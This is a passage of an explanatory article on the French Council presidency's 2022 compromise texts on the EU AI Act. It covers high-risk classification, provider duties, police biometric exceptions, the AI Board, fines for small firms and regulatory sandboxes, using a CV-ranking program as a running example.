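# The French presidency's compromise texts on the EU AI Act, January to June 2022

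## How the French drafts came about

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, then had to agree on the wording. While France chaired the Council from January to June 2022, French officials rewrote most of the proposal, one block of articles at a time. On 15 June they combined the blocks into a single text. The Czech Republic took over the chair in July and revised that text until ministers agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022. The Act became law in 2024.

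### What the Commission proposed

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems mainly according to what people use them for. Tristan Marcelin's timeline for the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025), lists the proposal's tiers as unacceptable, high and limited risk. Article 5 banned unacceptable practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with some exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. High-risk systems could go on sale only if they met requirements in areas such as risk management, training data, documentation and human oversight (Articles 8 to 15). Article 52 required openness about a small group of other systems, so that people would know they were talking to a machine or looking at a faked video. The proposal imposed no new duties on most remaining AI software, though Article 69 encouraged voluntary codes of conduct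 for it.

A system could count as high-risk if it was a safety-relevant product, or part of one, under the EU product laws in Annex II, or if it had a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.

A software company that develops a program to read CVs and rank job applicants, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name is the *provider*. A supermarket chain that buys the program to help it hire cashiers is the *user*. In the 2022 drafts, that word meant the organisation or person using a system under its own authority, not the applicant. (The adopted Act uses "deployer" instead.) The *intended purpose* is the use the provider specifies for the program, here ranking job applicants. Because recruitment is on the Annex III list, the program is high-risk and the company has to meet every requirement. If the company had sold similar software for sorting recipes, it would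 have had almost no obligations under the Act.

Before selling the program, the company must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the requirements. For recruitment software, the company does this itself, under a procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match that documentation. For some other systems, including certain biometric ones, an outside organisation called a notified body does the checking. The Commission took this scheme from EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers assess their goods and attach a CE mark. The scheme works well enough for a product with one declared use, but the Commission had written no special rule for AI that can do many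 things and has no single intended purpose.

The Commission wanted AI systems that are safe and respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement of existing law, and a single market in which national rules do not diverge, according to the French presidency's progress report of May 2022 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). Governments broadly shared these aims but disagreed about how much cost to companies the protections justified and how far the rules should bind their own police.

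### How the Council works on a proposal

The presidency of the Council rotates among member states every six months. Portugal held it when the proposal arrived, followed by Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic. Ministers do little of the drafting. For the AI Act, national officials went through the text in the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (WP TELECOM), while the presidency chaired the meetings and drafted the revisions.

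The presidency asks the delegations, which represent the member states in the Council, for written comments on a set of articles. Each delegation fills in a table with the current wording in one column and space beside it for drafting suggestions and remarks. For example, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) contains Estonia's comments on Articles 40 to 55a, which the Council's secretariat sent to the other delegations on 20 April 2022. The presidency then writes a version that it thinks more governments can accept, circulates it with a cover note on the main changes, and puts it on a meeting agenda.

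That version is a *presidency compromise text*. *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text* (Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a revised version of the proposed act that reflects consultation and deliberation by member states. It has no legal force, so companies need not follow it. The next presidency can discard it, and even the governments whose comments went into it have made no commitments.

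A compromise text still matters because drafters rarely start over. In January 2022, for example, France proposed letting small companies replace the prescribed technical documentation with something equivalent. Eleven months later, a Council press release (Council of EU, 2022) still listed documentation for small companies among the requirements the Council had made less burdensome. Compromise texts are also early evidence of where governments are heading, but the Council marks them LIMITE, which restricts their circulation, so outsiders often depended on leaks. Statewatch (2022), a civil liberties group that collects Council papers, put the first French text online on 28 January, fifteen days after the presidency had sent it to delegations.

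When the presidency judges that a text has enough support, it sends the text to the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper), made up of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to ministers. If ministers approve it, the text becomes the Council's *general approach*, its agreed position on the proposal. A general approach is not law, but it allows the Council to open negotiations with Parliament, known as trilogues, once Parliament has its own position. In the spring of 2022 Parliament was still some way from having one. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members in charge of the file, published their draft report on 20 April, and other members responded with thousands of amendments.

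### What France inherited

Slovenia had chaired eight working-party meetings on the proposal between July and November 2021, along with several online workshops and an informal meeting of telecoms ministers. On 12 October it asked delegations to comment on the first 29 articles within two weeks, and 18 member states replied. The draft followed on 29 November as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), document 14278/21.

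The Slovenian presidency's draft covers Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, which set out the law's scope, definitions, bans and rules for deciding what is high-risk. The presidency explained that it had lacked the time to go further, though it adjusted a few later articles to match its earlier changes and added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI. It presented the draft on 30 November 2021, a month before its term ended, so the detailed discussion fell to the French presidency, at its meeting of 11 January 2022.

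France thus started with a draft of the opening articles and a set of comments on Articles 8 to 29. Most delegations sent their comments on the rest of the text, Articles 30 to 85 and Annexes V to IX, only at the end of January. The EU's data protection authorities had also issued a joint opinion in June 2021, and the European Central Bank delivered its own on 29 December, which it presented to the working party on 10 February. When France circulated its articles on conformity assessment five days later, it held back one paragraph so that it could work in the bank's views.

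### The French texts

The Council gives all these notes the same title, in English or French, so they are easiest to tell apart by number. Most have a cover note in French and the legal text in English.

France began with 5293/22, on the requirements for high-risk systems, two days after the working party had gone through the Slovenian draft. The articles on the duties of providers and users followed in 5756/22, which Statewatch published in February. France then stopped taking the articles in numerical order and moved to standards and conformity assessment in 6239/22, then to the measures to support innovation in 6809/1/22 REV 1. It returned to the skipped articles in late April.

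For its April text on policing, 7052/22, France picked out the provisions across the whole Act that affect police, migration and asylum authorities, and invited justice and home affairs officials to a separate meeting on them. Several of those provisions were in articles that Slovenia had already redrafted, so France worked mainly, but not only, on Articles 8 to 85 and Annexes IV to IX.

The presidency issued four more texts between 25 April and 13 May: 8307/22 on notified bodies, national authorities and monitoring after sale; 8508/22 on penalties and final provisions; 8846/22 on the AI Board and market surveillance; and 9029/22 on general-purpose AI. The consolidated version, 10069/22, was the last in the series.

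| Date (2022) | Document | Provisions | Working-party meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | 5293/22 | Articles 8–15, Annex IV | 18 January |
| 3 February | 5756/22 | Articles 16–29 | 10 February |
| 15 February | 6239/22 | Articles 40–52 | 22 February |
| 7 March | 6809/1/22 REV 1 | Articles 53–55a, Annex VIIIa | 10 March |
| 4 April | 7052/22 | Policing, migration and asylum provisions | 7 April |
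| 25 April | 8307/22 | Articles 30–39 and 59–62 | 28 April |
| 3 May | 8508/22 | Articles 70–85 | 5 May |
| 6 May | 8846/22 | Articles 56–58a and 63–69 | 10 May |
| 13 May | 9029/22 | Articles 3(1b) and 4a–4c | 17 May |
| 15 June | 10069/22 | The whole text | 17 June |

Delegations had between two and seven days to read each of these versions before the meeting on it. That is very little time for a ministry that has to consult other ministries, so a government's silence at a meeting did not necessarily mean consent. Delegations gave their considered reactions later, in writing. On 24 March, for example, France asked for comments on Articles 40 to 55a, most of which the working party had discussed weeks before.

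When France combined the partial texts into a consolidated version, it updated the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) and made small technical corrections throughout. It also thoroughly revised the articles on regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing in response to delegations' comments. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, confirmed that member states discussed the consolidated version on 17 June.

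The drafts show additions to the Commission's proposal in bold and deletions with a line through them. In the consolidated version, underlining marks what France had changed since its own partial texts. Plain-text copies lose this formatting, so deleted words run straight into their replacements. For example, a plain-text copy of 9029/22 shows Article 52a in full, although France had deleted it, as the cover note records. The annex to 8508/22 can also mislead readers, because it opens with Articles 30 to 39 where they would expect Article 70. France also issued a revised version of that document, 8508/1/22 REV 1.

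### The progress report of 16 May 2022

In its progress report, document 8576/22, the French presidency said it aimed to balance the protection of security and fundamental rights with support for growth, competitiveness and innovation, and to make the rules clear and proportionate for those who have to apply them. It grouped its changes under six headings: requirements for high-risk systems, responsibilities along the chain from developer to user, compliance and governance, law enforcement, general-purpose AI, and support for innovation.

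The presidency also named the issues that it thought needed further work:

- the definition of an AI system, and the classification of systems as high-risk;
- the governance framework, which some delegations found too decentralised;
- the provisions on law enforcement, and the meaning of the exclusion for national security;
- the Commission's powers to update the annexes;
- the relationship between the Act and other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

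General-purpose AI is missing from this list, but that is weak evidence of agreement because there had been hardly any time for disagreement to surface. France had circulated its new articles on the subject on 13 May, the report was dated 16 May, and the working party was to discuss the articles on 17 May. (The presidency nonetheless counted the 17 May meeting among those already held.) The list is more reliable for the parts of the text that delegations had been debating since the previous year.

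The presidency addressed the report to Coreper, which was to pass it to the telecoms ministers for their meeting on 3 June. The presidency did not ask the ministers to approve any wording.

### From the French text to the law in force

- **5 July 2022:** the Czech presidency held a policy debate in the working party.
- **2 September 2022:** deadline for written comments on the second compromise text, 11124/22.
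- **22 and 29 September 2022:** the working party discussed the third compromise text, 12549/22.
- **19 October 2022:** the Czech presidency issued the fourth compromise text, 13102/22, for a meeting on 25 October.
- **6 December 2022:** ministers adopted the general approach.
- **June 2023:** Parliament adopted its amendments, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets beside the Council's text.
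- **2024:** Parliament and the Council adopted the Act, and the EU published it in July.
- **16 June 2026:** Parliament announced its approval of a set of amendments to the Act, in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).
- **29 June 2026:** the Council's final approval of those amendments was public, in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

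The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus on AI, are now in force, as the Slovenian news site siol.net reported in *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*. They changed some of the Act's deadlines, and the Act will take full effect in 2028.

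## High-risk AI: classification, duties and police use

Articles 8 to 15 of the Act apply only to high-risk systems, so most of a provider's costs depend on how the Act classifies its product. France barely changed the classification rules, but it lightened the duties attached to high-risk systems and let police use biometric systems more freely. The Council took some systems out of the high-risk category only later in 2022, under the Czech presidency.

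### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the June text from the Council of the EU contains three routes into the category:

- Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex II, such as a medical device, and that law requires an outside body to assess it before sale.
- Under Article 6(2), a safety component of such a product is high-risk if the law requires an outside assessment. It makes no difference whether the manufacturer sells the component with the product or separately.
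- Under Article 6(3), every system with a use on the Annex III list is high-risk.

Aircraft, cars, trains and ships have their own EU laws, listed in Section B of Annex II. For AI in these products, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

AI systems intended for a use listed in Annex III were automatically classified as high-risk. A regulator did not have to show that a particular recruitment program was likely to harm anyone, and the provider could not avoid the classification by showing that it was harmless. Article 7 let the Commission add uses to the list, but not remove them. New uses had to fall within the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed.

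The Commission had already proposed the automatic route, the special case for Section B and Article 7. Slovenia rewrote Article 6 to make its logic clearer, in the Council of the EU's draft of November 2021, and France kept Slovenia's three paragraphs. Slovenia also made the main changes to Annex III:

| Part of Annex III | Change from the Commission's list | Presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Adds digital infrastructure and the control of emissions and pollution | Slovenia |
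| Essential services | Adds insurance premiums, underwriting and claims | Slovenia |
| Law enforcement | Removes crime analytics (searching large data sets for hidden patterns) | Slovenia |
| Opening sentence | Only the uses named under each letter count, not whole areas such as education | France |
| Travel documents | Removes a redundant phrase about detecting forgeries | France |

Plain-text copies of the June text still print the deleted entry on crime analytics, as point 6(g).

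Several governments thought the high-risk list was too broad. In its progress report of May 2022, the French presidency acknowledged doubts about the classification method, which could cover systems unlikely to seriously violate fundamental rights or create other significant risks (Council of the EU). It left the question for later discussion and proposed no new wording.

France also left the definition of AI open. The Commission had defined an AI system as software developed with one of the techniques in Annex I, which range from machine learning to ordinary statistical methods. Slovenia tried to exclude traditional software by adding that the system must infer, through "learning, reasoning or modelling", how to reach goals set by people. Some governments still found the definition ambiguous and too broad, since a spreadsheet model might also be said to infer something.

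### Lighter requirements

The June text repeats France's January version of Articles 8 to 15 with few changes.

Article 9 requires providers to manage a system's risks throughout its life. The Commission wanted them to analyse all known and foreseeable risks. France limited this to the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that are most likely to occur, given the system's intended purpose. It then added that Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through design, development or adequate technical information. The presidency argued that providers should be responsible only for risks they can realistically address.

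For the company selling CV-ranking software, the rule works sensibly in ordinary cases. The company has to address a model that marks down applicants for career breaks, because it can change the training data, but not a shop manager who ignores the ranking and hires a relative. However, the rule also excludes any serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce through design, and such a risk may be the best reason for keeping a product off the market. Article 9(4) still requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, though a provider could argue that risks outside the article do not count towards it.

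The presidency also accepted that the requirements can conflict. Its cover note to the Council of the EU's January text gives two examples: accuracy against robustness, and privacy against fairness. In the second case, a company checking whether its recruitment software treats ethnic groups equally needs data on applicants' ethnicity, but data protection law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. Under the French Article 9(3), providers minimise risks while "achieving an appropriate balance" between the measures. The text does not rank the requirements, so the provider decides how to balance them. It must record any trade-off in its technical documentation, which inspectors can examine.

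The Commission's Article 10 required training, validation and testing data to be free of errors and complete. France inserted "to the best extent possible", arguing that no data set is entirely free of errors. The criteria for judging this, set out in a recital in the June text, are technical feasibility, the state of the art, the availability of data, and the steps the provider takes to make up for shortcomings. Systems that do not learn from data, such as those built on hand-written rules, must meet the standard only for their testing data.

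France also narrowed the duty to examine data for bias, although its cover note does not list this among the main changes. The Commission's proposal would have required providers to look for any possible bias. The French text covers only biases likely to affect people's health and safety or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

Article 11 now allowed small companies to use equivalent documentation, but only with the competent authority's approval, so a start-up might lose the time it saved on paperwork while waiting for an answer. Article 12 no longer required logging functions to follow recognised standards, because standards are voluntary. Article 14 required providers to make human oversight possible only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances".

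Some changes added work for providers and users. Instructions for use had to state what computing resources the system needed and, where relevant, how users could collect and read its logs. Providers and users had to keep the logs they controlled for at least six months, unless other law provided otherwise. The Commission had asked for an "appropriate" period. Users also had to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

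### When someone else becomes the provider

AI products often change hands and change form, so the June text has a new Article 23a on who carries the provider's duties. A distributor, importer, user or anyone else becomes the provider of a new high-risk system if they:

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
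- change the intended purpose of a high-risk system;
- make a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system, meaning a change that affects its compliance with the requirements;
- change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the supermarket chain retrains the CV-ranking software on its own hiring records, the chain may well become the provider, because a recital gives new training data as an example of a change that can affect compliance. The chain would then need its own conformity assessment. The same would happen if it bought a general document sorter and set it to rank applicants. A system that keeps learning after sale does not count as modified, as long as the original provider planned the changes and had them assessed in advance.

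The original provider of a high-risk system stops being its provider when someone else changes the system's purpose or substantially modifies it. It is less clear whether rebranding, covered by point (a), has the same effect, because plain-text copies of the compromise print "(a) (b) or (c)" where the Commission's proposal listed only points (b) and (c). The maker of a system that was not high-risk never had the high-risk duties, so it does not need to be released from them.

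The manufacturer of a product such as a machine or toy is treated as the provider of its AI safety component if the component is sold with the product under the manufacturer's name. France also made a foreign provider's EU representative jointly liable with the provider for defective systems. This gave claimants someone in the EU to sue, but made representatives harder to find.

### Police use

Article 5(1)(d) bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions. A typical case is a street camera that compares people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage.

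France's April Council of the EU text on policing narrowed the definition of these systems. It excluded systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, and systems that check identity solely to give access to a service, a device or a building, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. The June recitals justify this on the grounds that such systems have a minor effect on people's rights compared with systems that may process the biometric data of large numbers of people. The recitals also exclude prisons and border control areas from the definition of publicly accessible spaces, so the ban does not apply there.

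The Commission had allowed live identification for three purposes: finding victims of crime, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects. For suspects, the offence had to be on the list of 32 in the EU's law on the European arrest warrant and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Slovenia added threats to critical infrastructure. France added any other specific offence for which national law sets a maximum sentence of at least five years. This widened the exception considerably, because each government writes its own criminal code and the test is based on the highest possible sentence rather than the likely one.

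France also exempted identity checks. Where other law allows such checks, police could use biometric systems to identify a person who refuses to give their name or cannot give it after an accident. Officers would not need prior authorisation under the Act. The June version also protects migration and asylum authorities' use of the EU's large migration and security databases.

Two rules let police act first and seek permission afterwards. Article 5(3) requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use of live identification. The Commission had already allowed police to start without approval in an emergency, and Slovenia added that they must apply without undue delay and stop at once if refused. Article 47(1a), which France wrote, concerns high-risk systems that have not completed their conformity assessment. Normally a market surveillance authority must agree before anyone uses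 such a system, but France let police put one into service in urgent cases and apply during or after its use. If the authority refused, police had to stop, but the June text has no rule on the results they had already obtained.

The presidency defended these changes by citing the particular constraints of police work and the need for flexibility in emergencies. Some governments wanted stricter limits in Article 5, while others wanted fewer bans and fewer police systems classified as high-risk.

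Statewatch objected in *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence* that the April text would make mass biometric surveillance in public easier and greatly reduce what the authorities had to disclose. It relied on a report by EurActiv, a Brussels news site, that France wanted to keep police and migration systems out of the public EU database. The April text instead kept those systems in the database, but their entries would omit the specific context and conditions of use. That is still a loss, because the entries would tell the public little about where police are using a system.

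Other critics rejected the whole approach, and saw France as widening exceptions that were already too wide. In their 2021 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. CDT Europe (2023), the Brussels office of a digital rights group, wanted a ban on untargeted facial recognition by police, and a moratorium on targeted use until robust safeguards existed.

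### The December text

In response to the complaint about harmless systems, the Czech presidency kept Annex III as the starting point but excluded from the high-risk category any system whose output is "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Comments on the Czech draft circulated by the Council of the EU show that the Commission was to specify when an output is purely accessory within a year of the Act's entry into force. Providers would have had to judge this themselves until then.

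The Council also narrowed the definition of AI to systems developed through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, according to *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023). The definition no longer included a separate category for statistical methods. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) praised the work on the definition and the classification rules but remained "gravely troubled" by the overall direction.

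The general approach kept most of the French presidency's relaxations of the requirements, including the limit on risks in Article 9, the "best extent possible" standard for data and the alternative documentation for small firms. The Czech presidency changed Annex III more than France had. It removed police detection of deepfakes, checks on travel documents, and emissions and pollution from the list, and restricted the insurance entry to life and health insurance.

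The provisions on five-year offences and after-the-fact authorisation for police also stayed. CDT Europe objected that the December text exempted police and migration authorities from high-risk requirements and weakened the biometric ban. According to Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act*, several other civil society groups were unhappy with the result.

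### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose the supermarket chain receives 400 applications for cashier jobs and can buy one of two programs. The first ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 40. The second puts each application in a folder for the branch named on the form, and a recruiter reads all 400.

Under the June text, both programs are very probably high-risk. Annex III covers recruitment systems, including those that screen or filter applications, however little they influence the outcome. The folder program's provider would have to set up risk management, check its data, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, even though the program only does clerical sorting.

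Under the December text, the ranking program remains high-risk because 360 people lose their chance based on its output. The folder program is not classified as high-risk, since its output is purely accessory. In clear cases like these, the reform does what its supporters wanted.

The classification rule works less well if a chain buys a program that ranks job applications and promises that a recruiter will read all 400 in ranked order. The ranking is then officially only an aid, but a tired recruiter may give the last hundred applications a few seconds each. Article 14 includes a warning about this tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider also has to classify the program before selling it, when it may not know how carefully each customer will read the applications.

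### The rule in the adopted Act

Parliament and the Council kept the idea of an exemption but replaced the "purely accessory" test. Under Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
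- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Ranking applicants is profiling because it evaluates them automatically from their personal data, so the ranking program in the hard case above is high-risk however carefully the recruiter reads. The folder program performs a narrow procedural task and remains exempt. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system.

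The Commission proposed that the Act should apply 24 months after entering into force, and France wanted 36 to give member states more time to prepare, as Agence Europe reported. The adopted Act returned to 24 months for most provisions, which meant August 2026 for Annex III systems. The 2026 amendments then postponed the high-risk duties. The dates under negotiation were 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety laws, which is consistent with the Slovenian report that the Act takes full effect in 2028.

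## Supervision, penalties and testing

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, so the Act relies on public authorities to catch mistakes afterwards. France kept national governments in charge of that work and gave them more freedom in organising it. At EU level, it gave member states control of the AI Board, which the Commission had planned to chair. It also cut the maximum fines for small firms and let companies test unfinished high-risk systems on real people, in some cases without a regulator's supervision.

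### National authorities

The Commission wanted each member state to name one *national supervisory authority*. This body would normally be both the notifying authority, which approves and monitors the notified bodies that assess certain high-risk systems, and the market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems on the market. A member state could split these roles only for organisational and administrative reasons.

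Article 59 of the Council of the EU's June text drops the single national supervisory authority. Each member state needs at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and it can give both jobs to one body or spread them across several. According to the Council's progress report, the presidency wanted to simplify the structure and give governments more flexibility. The redraft was not quite finished, because Article 62(4) still requires makers of AI medical devices to report certain incidents to the national supervisory authority, which the rest of the text no longer includes.

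Under Article 63, the responsible authority depends on the system. The body that already checks toys or lifts also checks the AI in them. Financial supervisors check AI that banks use to provide financial services. For police and migration systems, governments choose between the data protection authority and whichever body already supervises the police force or migration agency. A government could assign a bank's CV-ranking software to a regulator other than the financial supervisor, because hiring staff is not a financial service.

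France also reduced how often governments must report on whether these authorities have enough money and staff. The Commission had proposed annual reports. The June text requires a report one year after the Act enters into force, and then only before the Commission's periodic reviews, which are four years apart. The Commission could therefore go years without learning that an authority is underfunded.

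The adopted Act keeps the French minimum of one authority of each kind, but each state must also name a single point of contact.

### The AI Board

France changed who sits on the Board and who runs it:

| | Commission's proposal | June text |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | One representative per member state and eight independent experts |
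| Chair | The Commission | A member state's representative |
| Commission's role | Chairs, calls meetings and sets the agenda | Attends without a vote; calls meetings and prepares the agenda at the chair's request |
| EDPS | Member | Observer |
| Rules of procedure | Simple majority, with the Commission's consent | Two-thirds majority of the states' representatives |

Plain-text copies of the June text still print the Commission's right to approve the rules of procedure, which France had probably crossed out.

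The national representatives would select the eight experts, with two each representing small firms and start-ups, large companies, academia and civil society. All members would serve three-year terms, renewable once, as Agence Europe's *French Presidency details structure and powers of future European Artificial Intelligence Committee* also reported. The 27 governments could easily outvote the experts.

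The Board also gained the tasks of advising on changes to the list of high-risk uses, helping the Commission prepare secondary legislation, and working with EU bodies in fields such as competition and product safety. These tasks were advisory, and the Board could neither order a national authority to open an investigation nor overturn its decisions.

The Commission kept a stronger power under Article 66. If one country restricts an AI system, any other government or the Commission has three months to object. The Commission then decides, within nine months of the original notification, whether the restriction is justified. For banned practices, France shortened these periods to 30 and 60 days. The member states took over running the Board, but the Commission could still settle disputes about individual products. Some governments still found enforcement too decentralised for services sold online,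 and France left their concern for later discussion.

The adopted Act does not include the eight expert seats, and its Board has one representative per member state. The Council's general approach had already provided another channel for stakeholders, a permanent subgroup, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act*. The adopted Act has a separate advisory forum for stakeholders.

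### Guidelines and inspections

France also gave the Commission more work through Article 58a, which requires it to issue practical guidelines on its own initiative or when the member states or the Board ask for them. The guidelines are to cover the high-risk requirements, the bans, substantial modification, the Annex III uses, the transparency duties and the overlap with other EU laws. They could help a small company that cannot tell whether retraining its software counts as a substantial modification. But the June text sets no deadline for the guidelines, so the company might have to decide before they appear. The adopted Act keeps the duty in Article 96.

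Inspectors could examine a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks required. Under Article 63(9), an authority could see source code only if it gave reasons and met two conditions. The code had to be necessary for judging whether the system complied, and the authority had to have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The Commission had included the first condition, and France added the second.

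If an authority suspected that the CV-ranking software marked down women, it would have to study the training data, and perhaps submit pairs of applications that differ only in the first name, before seeing the source code. That order makes sense for software that learns from data, because its behaviour depends largely on what it has learned and inspectors may find little in the source code. A provider could still use the second condition to delay inspectors by arguing that one more test would answer their question. The adopted Act contains both conditions.

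### Fines and relief for small firms

Article 71 sets maximum fines, and national authorities or courts decide the actual amount. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. The Council of the EU's May text introduced a lower ceiling for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, and the June text revised it:

| Infringement | General maximum | SME maximum, May | SME maximum, June |
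|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Other duties | €20 million or 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €10 million or 2% | 3% | 1% |

Oddly, the May version set a higher percentage for small firms than for large ones for misleading an authority. The June version halved the general percentage in every row.

If the CV-ranking company has a turnover of €4 million and fails to document its system properly, the maximum fine under the June text is €80,000 rather than €20 million. The presidency justified the reduction by citing small firms' importance to the AI industry and the constraints they face. However, a small company's software can reject as many applicants as a large company's, and €80,000 may be less than the cost of complying, in which case the authority's power to order the product off the market is the more serious threat.

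France also moved breaches of the data-quality rules in Article 10 to the middle bracket of fines. The Commission had put them in the same bracket as banned practices. France wanted to prevent two countries from fining a company for the same infringement, but its wording only requires an authority to take another country's earlier fine into account.

Article 55a also exempts microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million) from setting up a quality management system, which the presidency had identified as one of their main costs. They still have to manage risks, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. A separate paragraph relieves small firms of duties for general-purpose AI. France did not adapt Annex VI to match the quality management exemption, so a microenterprise assessing its own product would still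 have to verify a system that it does not need to have.

The adopted Act replaced this exemption with a simplified system for microenterprises. It also changed the maximum fines to €35 million or 7%, €15 million or 3%, and €7.5 million or 1%. For SMEs, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, which is €120,000 for the company in the example.

### More time to prepare

Besides the 36-month delay for most of the Act, the May and June texts gave governments 12 months instead of three to set up their authorities and notified bodies. The cover note to the May text cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model for the 36-month delay, although that law gave organisations only two years to prepare.

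The rules on fines would still start to apply after 12 months, two years before most of the duties they were meant to enforce. The adopted Act kept the 12-month period for the rules on governance.

### A sandbox, step by step

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company develop and test an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The Commission had proposed the idea with few details. France added many in the Council of the EU's March text, then cut some in June to give governments more flexibility. Under the June version of Article 53, the CV-ranking company would go through these steps:

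1. **Application.** The company applies to the national authority, alone or with a partner such as the supermarket chain. The authority selects participants using criteria based on common EU principles. SMEs get priority if they qualify, and entry is free apart from exceptional costs.
2. **Plan.** The company and the authority agree on a specific plan. The March text lists the minimum contents: who is involved, what the system is for, which legal questions need an answer, how to control risks, and what the company must achieve before it leaves.
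3. **Supervision.** The authority guides the work and can bring in others, such as notified bodies. Because the software processes personal data, the data protection authority takes part too.
4. **Protection from fines.** If the company keeps to the plan and conditions and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act or other applicable law.
5. **Liability.** The company remains liable for damage. An applicant whom the software harmed could still sue for compensation.
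6. **Exit.** On request, the authority gives the company written proof of what it successfully did in the sandbox. Inspectors and notified bodies may take this into account later, but it is not a certificate of compliance.

In March, France proposed that authorities should take no enforcement action against a participant acting in good faith. The June text narrowed this protection, so that an authority could not fine the participant but could still order it to change or stop what it was doing.

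In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Estonia had called the March text too prescriptive and wanted authorities to decide the length of participation and the contents of plans themselves. France removed the limit of two years plus a one-year extension and told authorities to use their powers flexibly to support innovation. The March text had required a company to reduce any significant risk immediately or suspend its work. Plain-text copies do not show clearly whether this rule remained in the June text.

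In their negotiations, the Council and Parliament still had to settle how much the written proof would count. In July 2023, a note from the Council of the EU (2023) discussed requiring companies to include the sandbox results in their declaration of conformity, so that inspectors would have to consider them.

The French texts left it to member states whether to set up sandboxes. The adopted Act requires every member state to have at least one, alone or jointly with others, and originally set a deadline of 2 August 2026. The common rules on how sandboxes should work were still a draft in March 2026, when the EDPS (2026) submitted comments on them. Article 57 of the amended Act gives the current deadline.

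### Personal data in the sandbox

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data and generally cannot reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. This is awkward for a developer who wants to train a disease-prediction system on old patient records. The Commission's Article 54 therefore let sandbox participants reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose. The project had to serve a substantial public interest, and anonymised or synthetic data had to be inadequate for the task. Participants also had to keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them afterwards.

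France's March text removed the limit to data "lawfully collected for other purposes" and created a new legal basis for processing personal data in a sandbox. A participant could then have relied on the AI Act to collect new data as well.

In June, France withdrew this provision. It explained in its cover note that the provision lacked legal certainty and that someone might challenge it in court for not complying with the GDPR. Even the Commission's narrower version, Article 54, had raised doubts. *Sandboxes for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a briefing from the European Institute of Public Administration, asked whether the article would override the GDPR or merely supplement it. Sandboxes are supposed to reduce legal risk, so it made little sense to base one on a rule that a court might strike down after a company had trained its system.

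France kept a longer list of acceptable purposes, adding energy, transport, cybersecurity and the resilience of critical infrastructure. Recruitment is not on the list, so a CV-ranking company would need another legal basis. Police projects need a specific national or EU law. Article 59 of the adopted Act also leaves other legal bases under data protection law unchanged.

### Testing on people outside a sandbox

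France's most contentious addition in this area was Article 54a, which lets providers test Annex III systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The progress report calls this "unsupervised" testing. If a test meets all the conditions, it does not count as putting the system on the market or into service, so the provider can run it before the conformity assessment.

Annex III as it stood in June 2022 covered the dispatch of ambulances and fire crews but not triage inside a hospital, so a tool that ranks patients in a waiting room would not qualify through it. The adopted Act added emergency triage. Recruitment was on the June 2022 list, so suppose the company wants to try its CV-ranking software in five of the chain's shops for three months.

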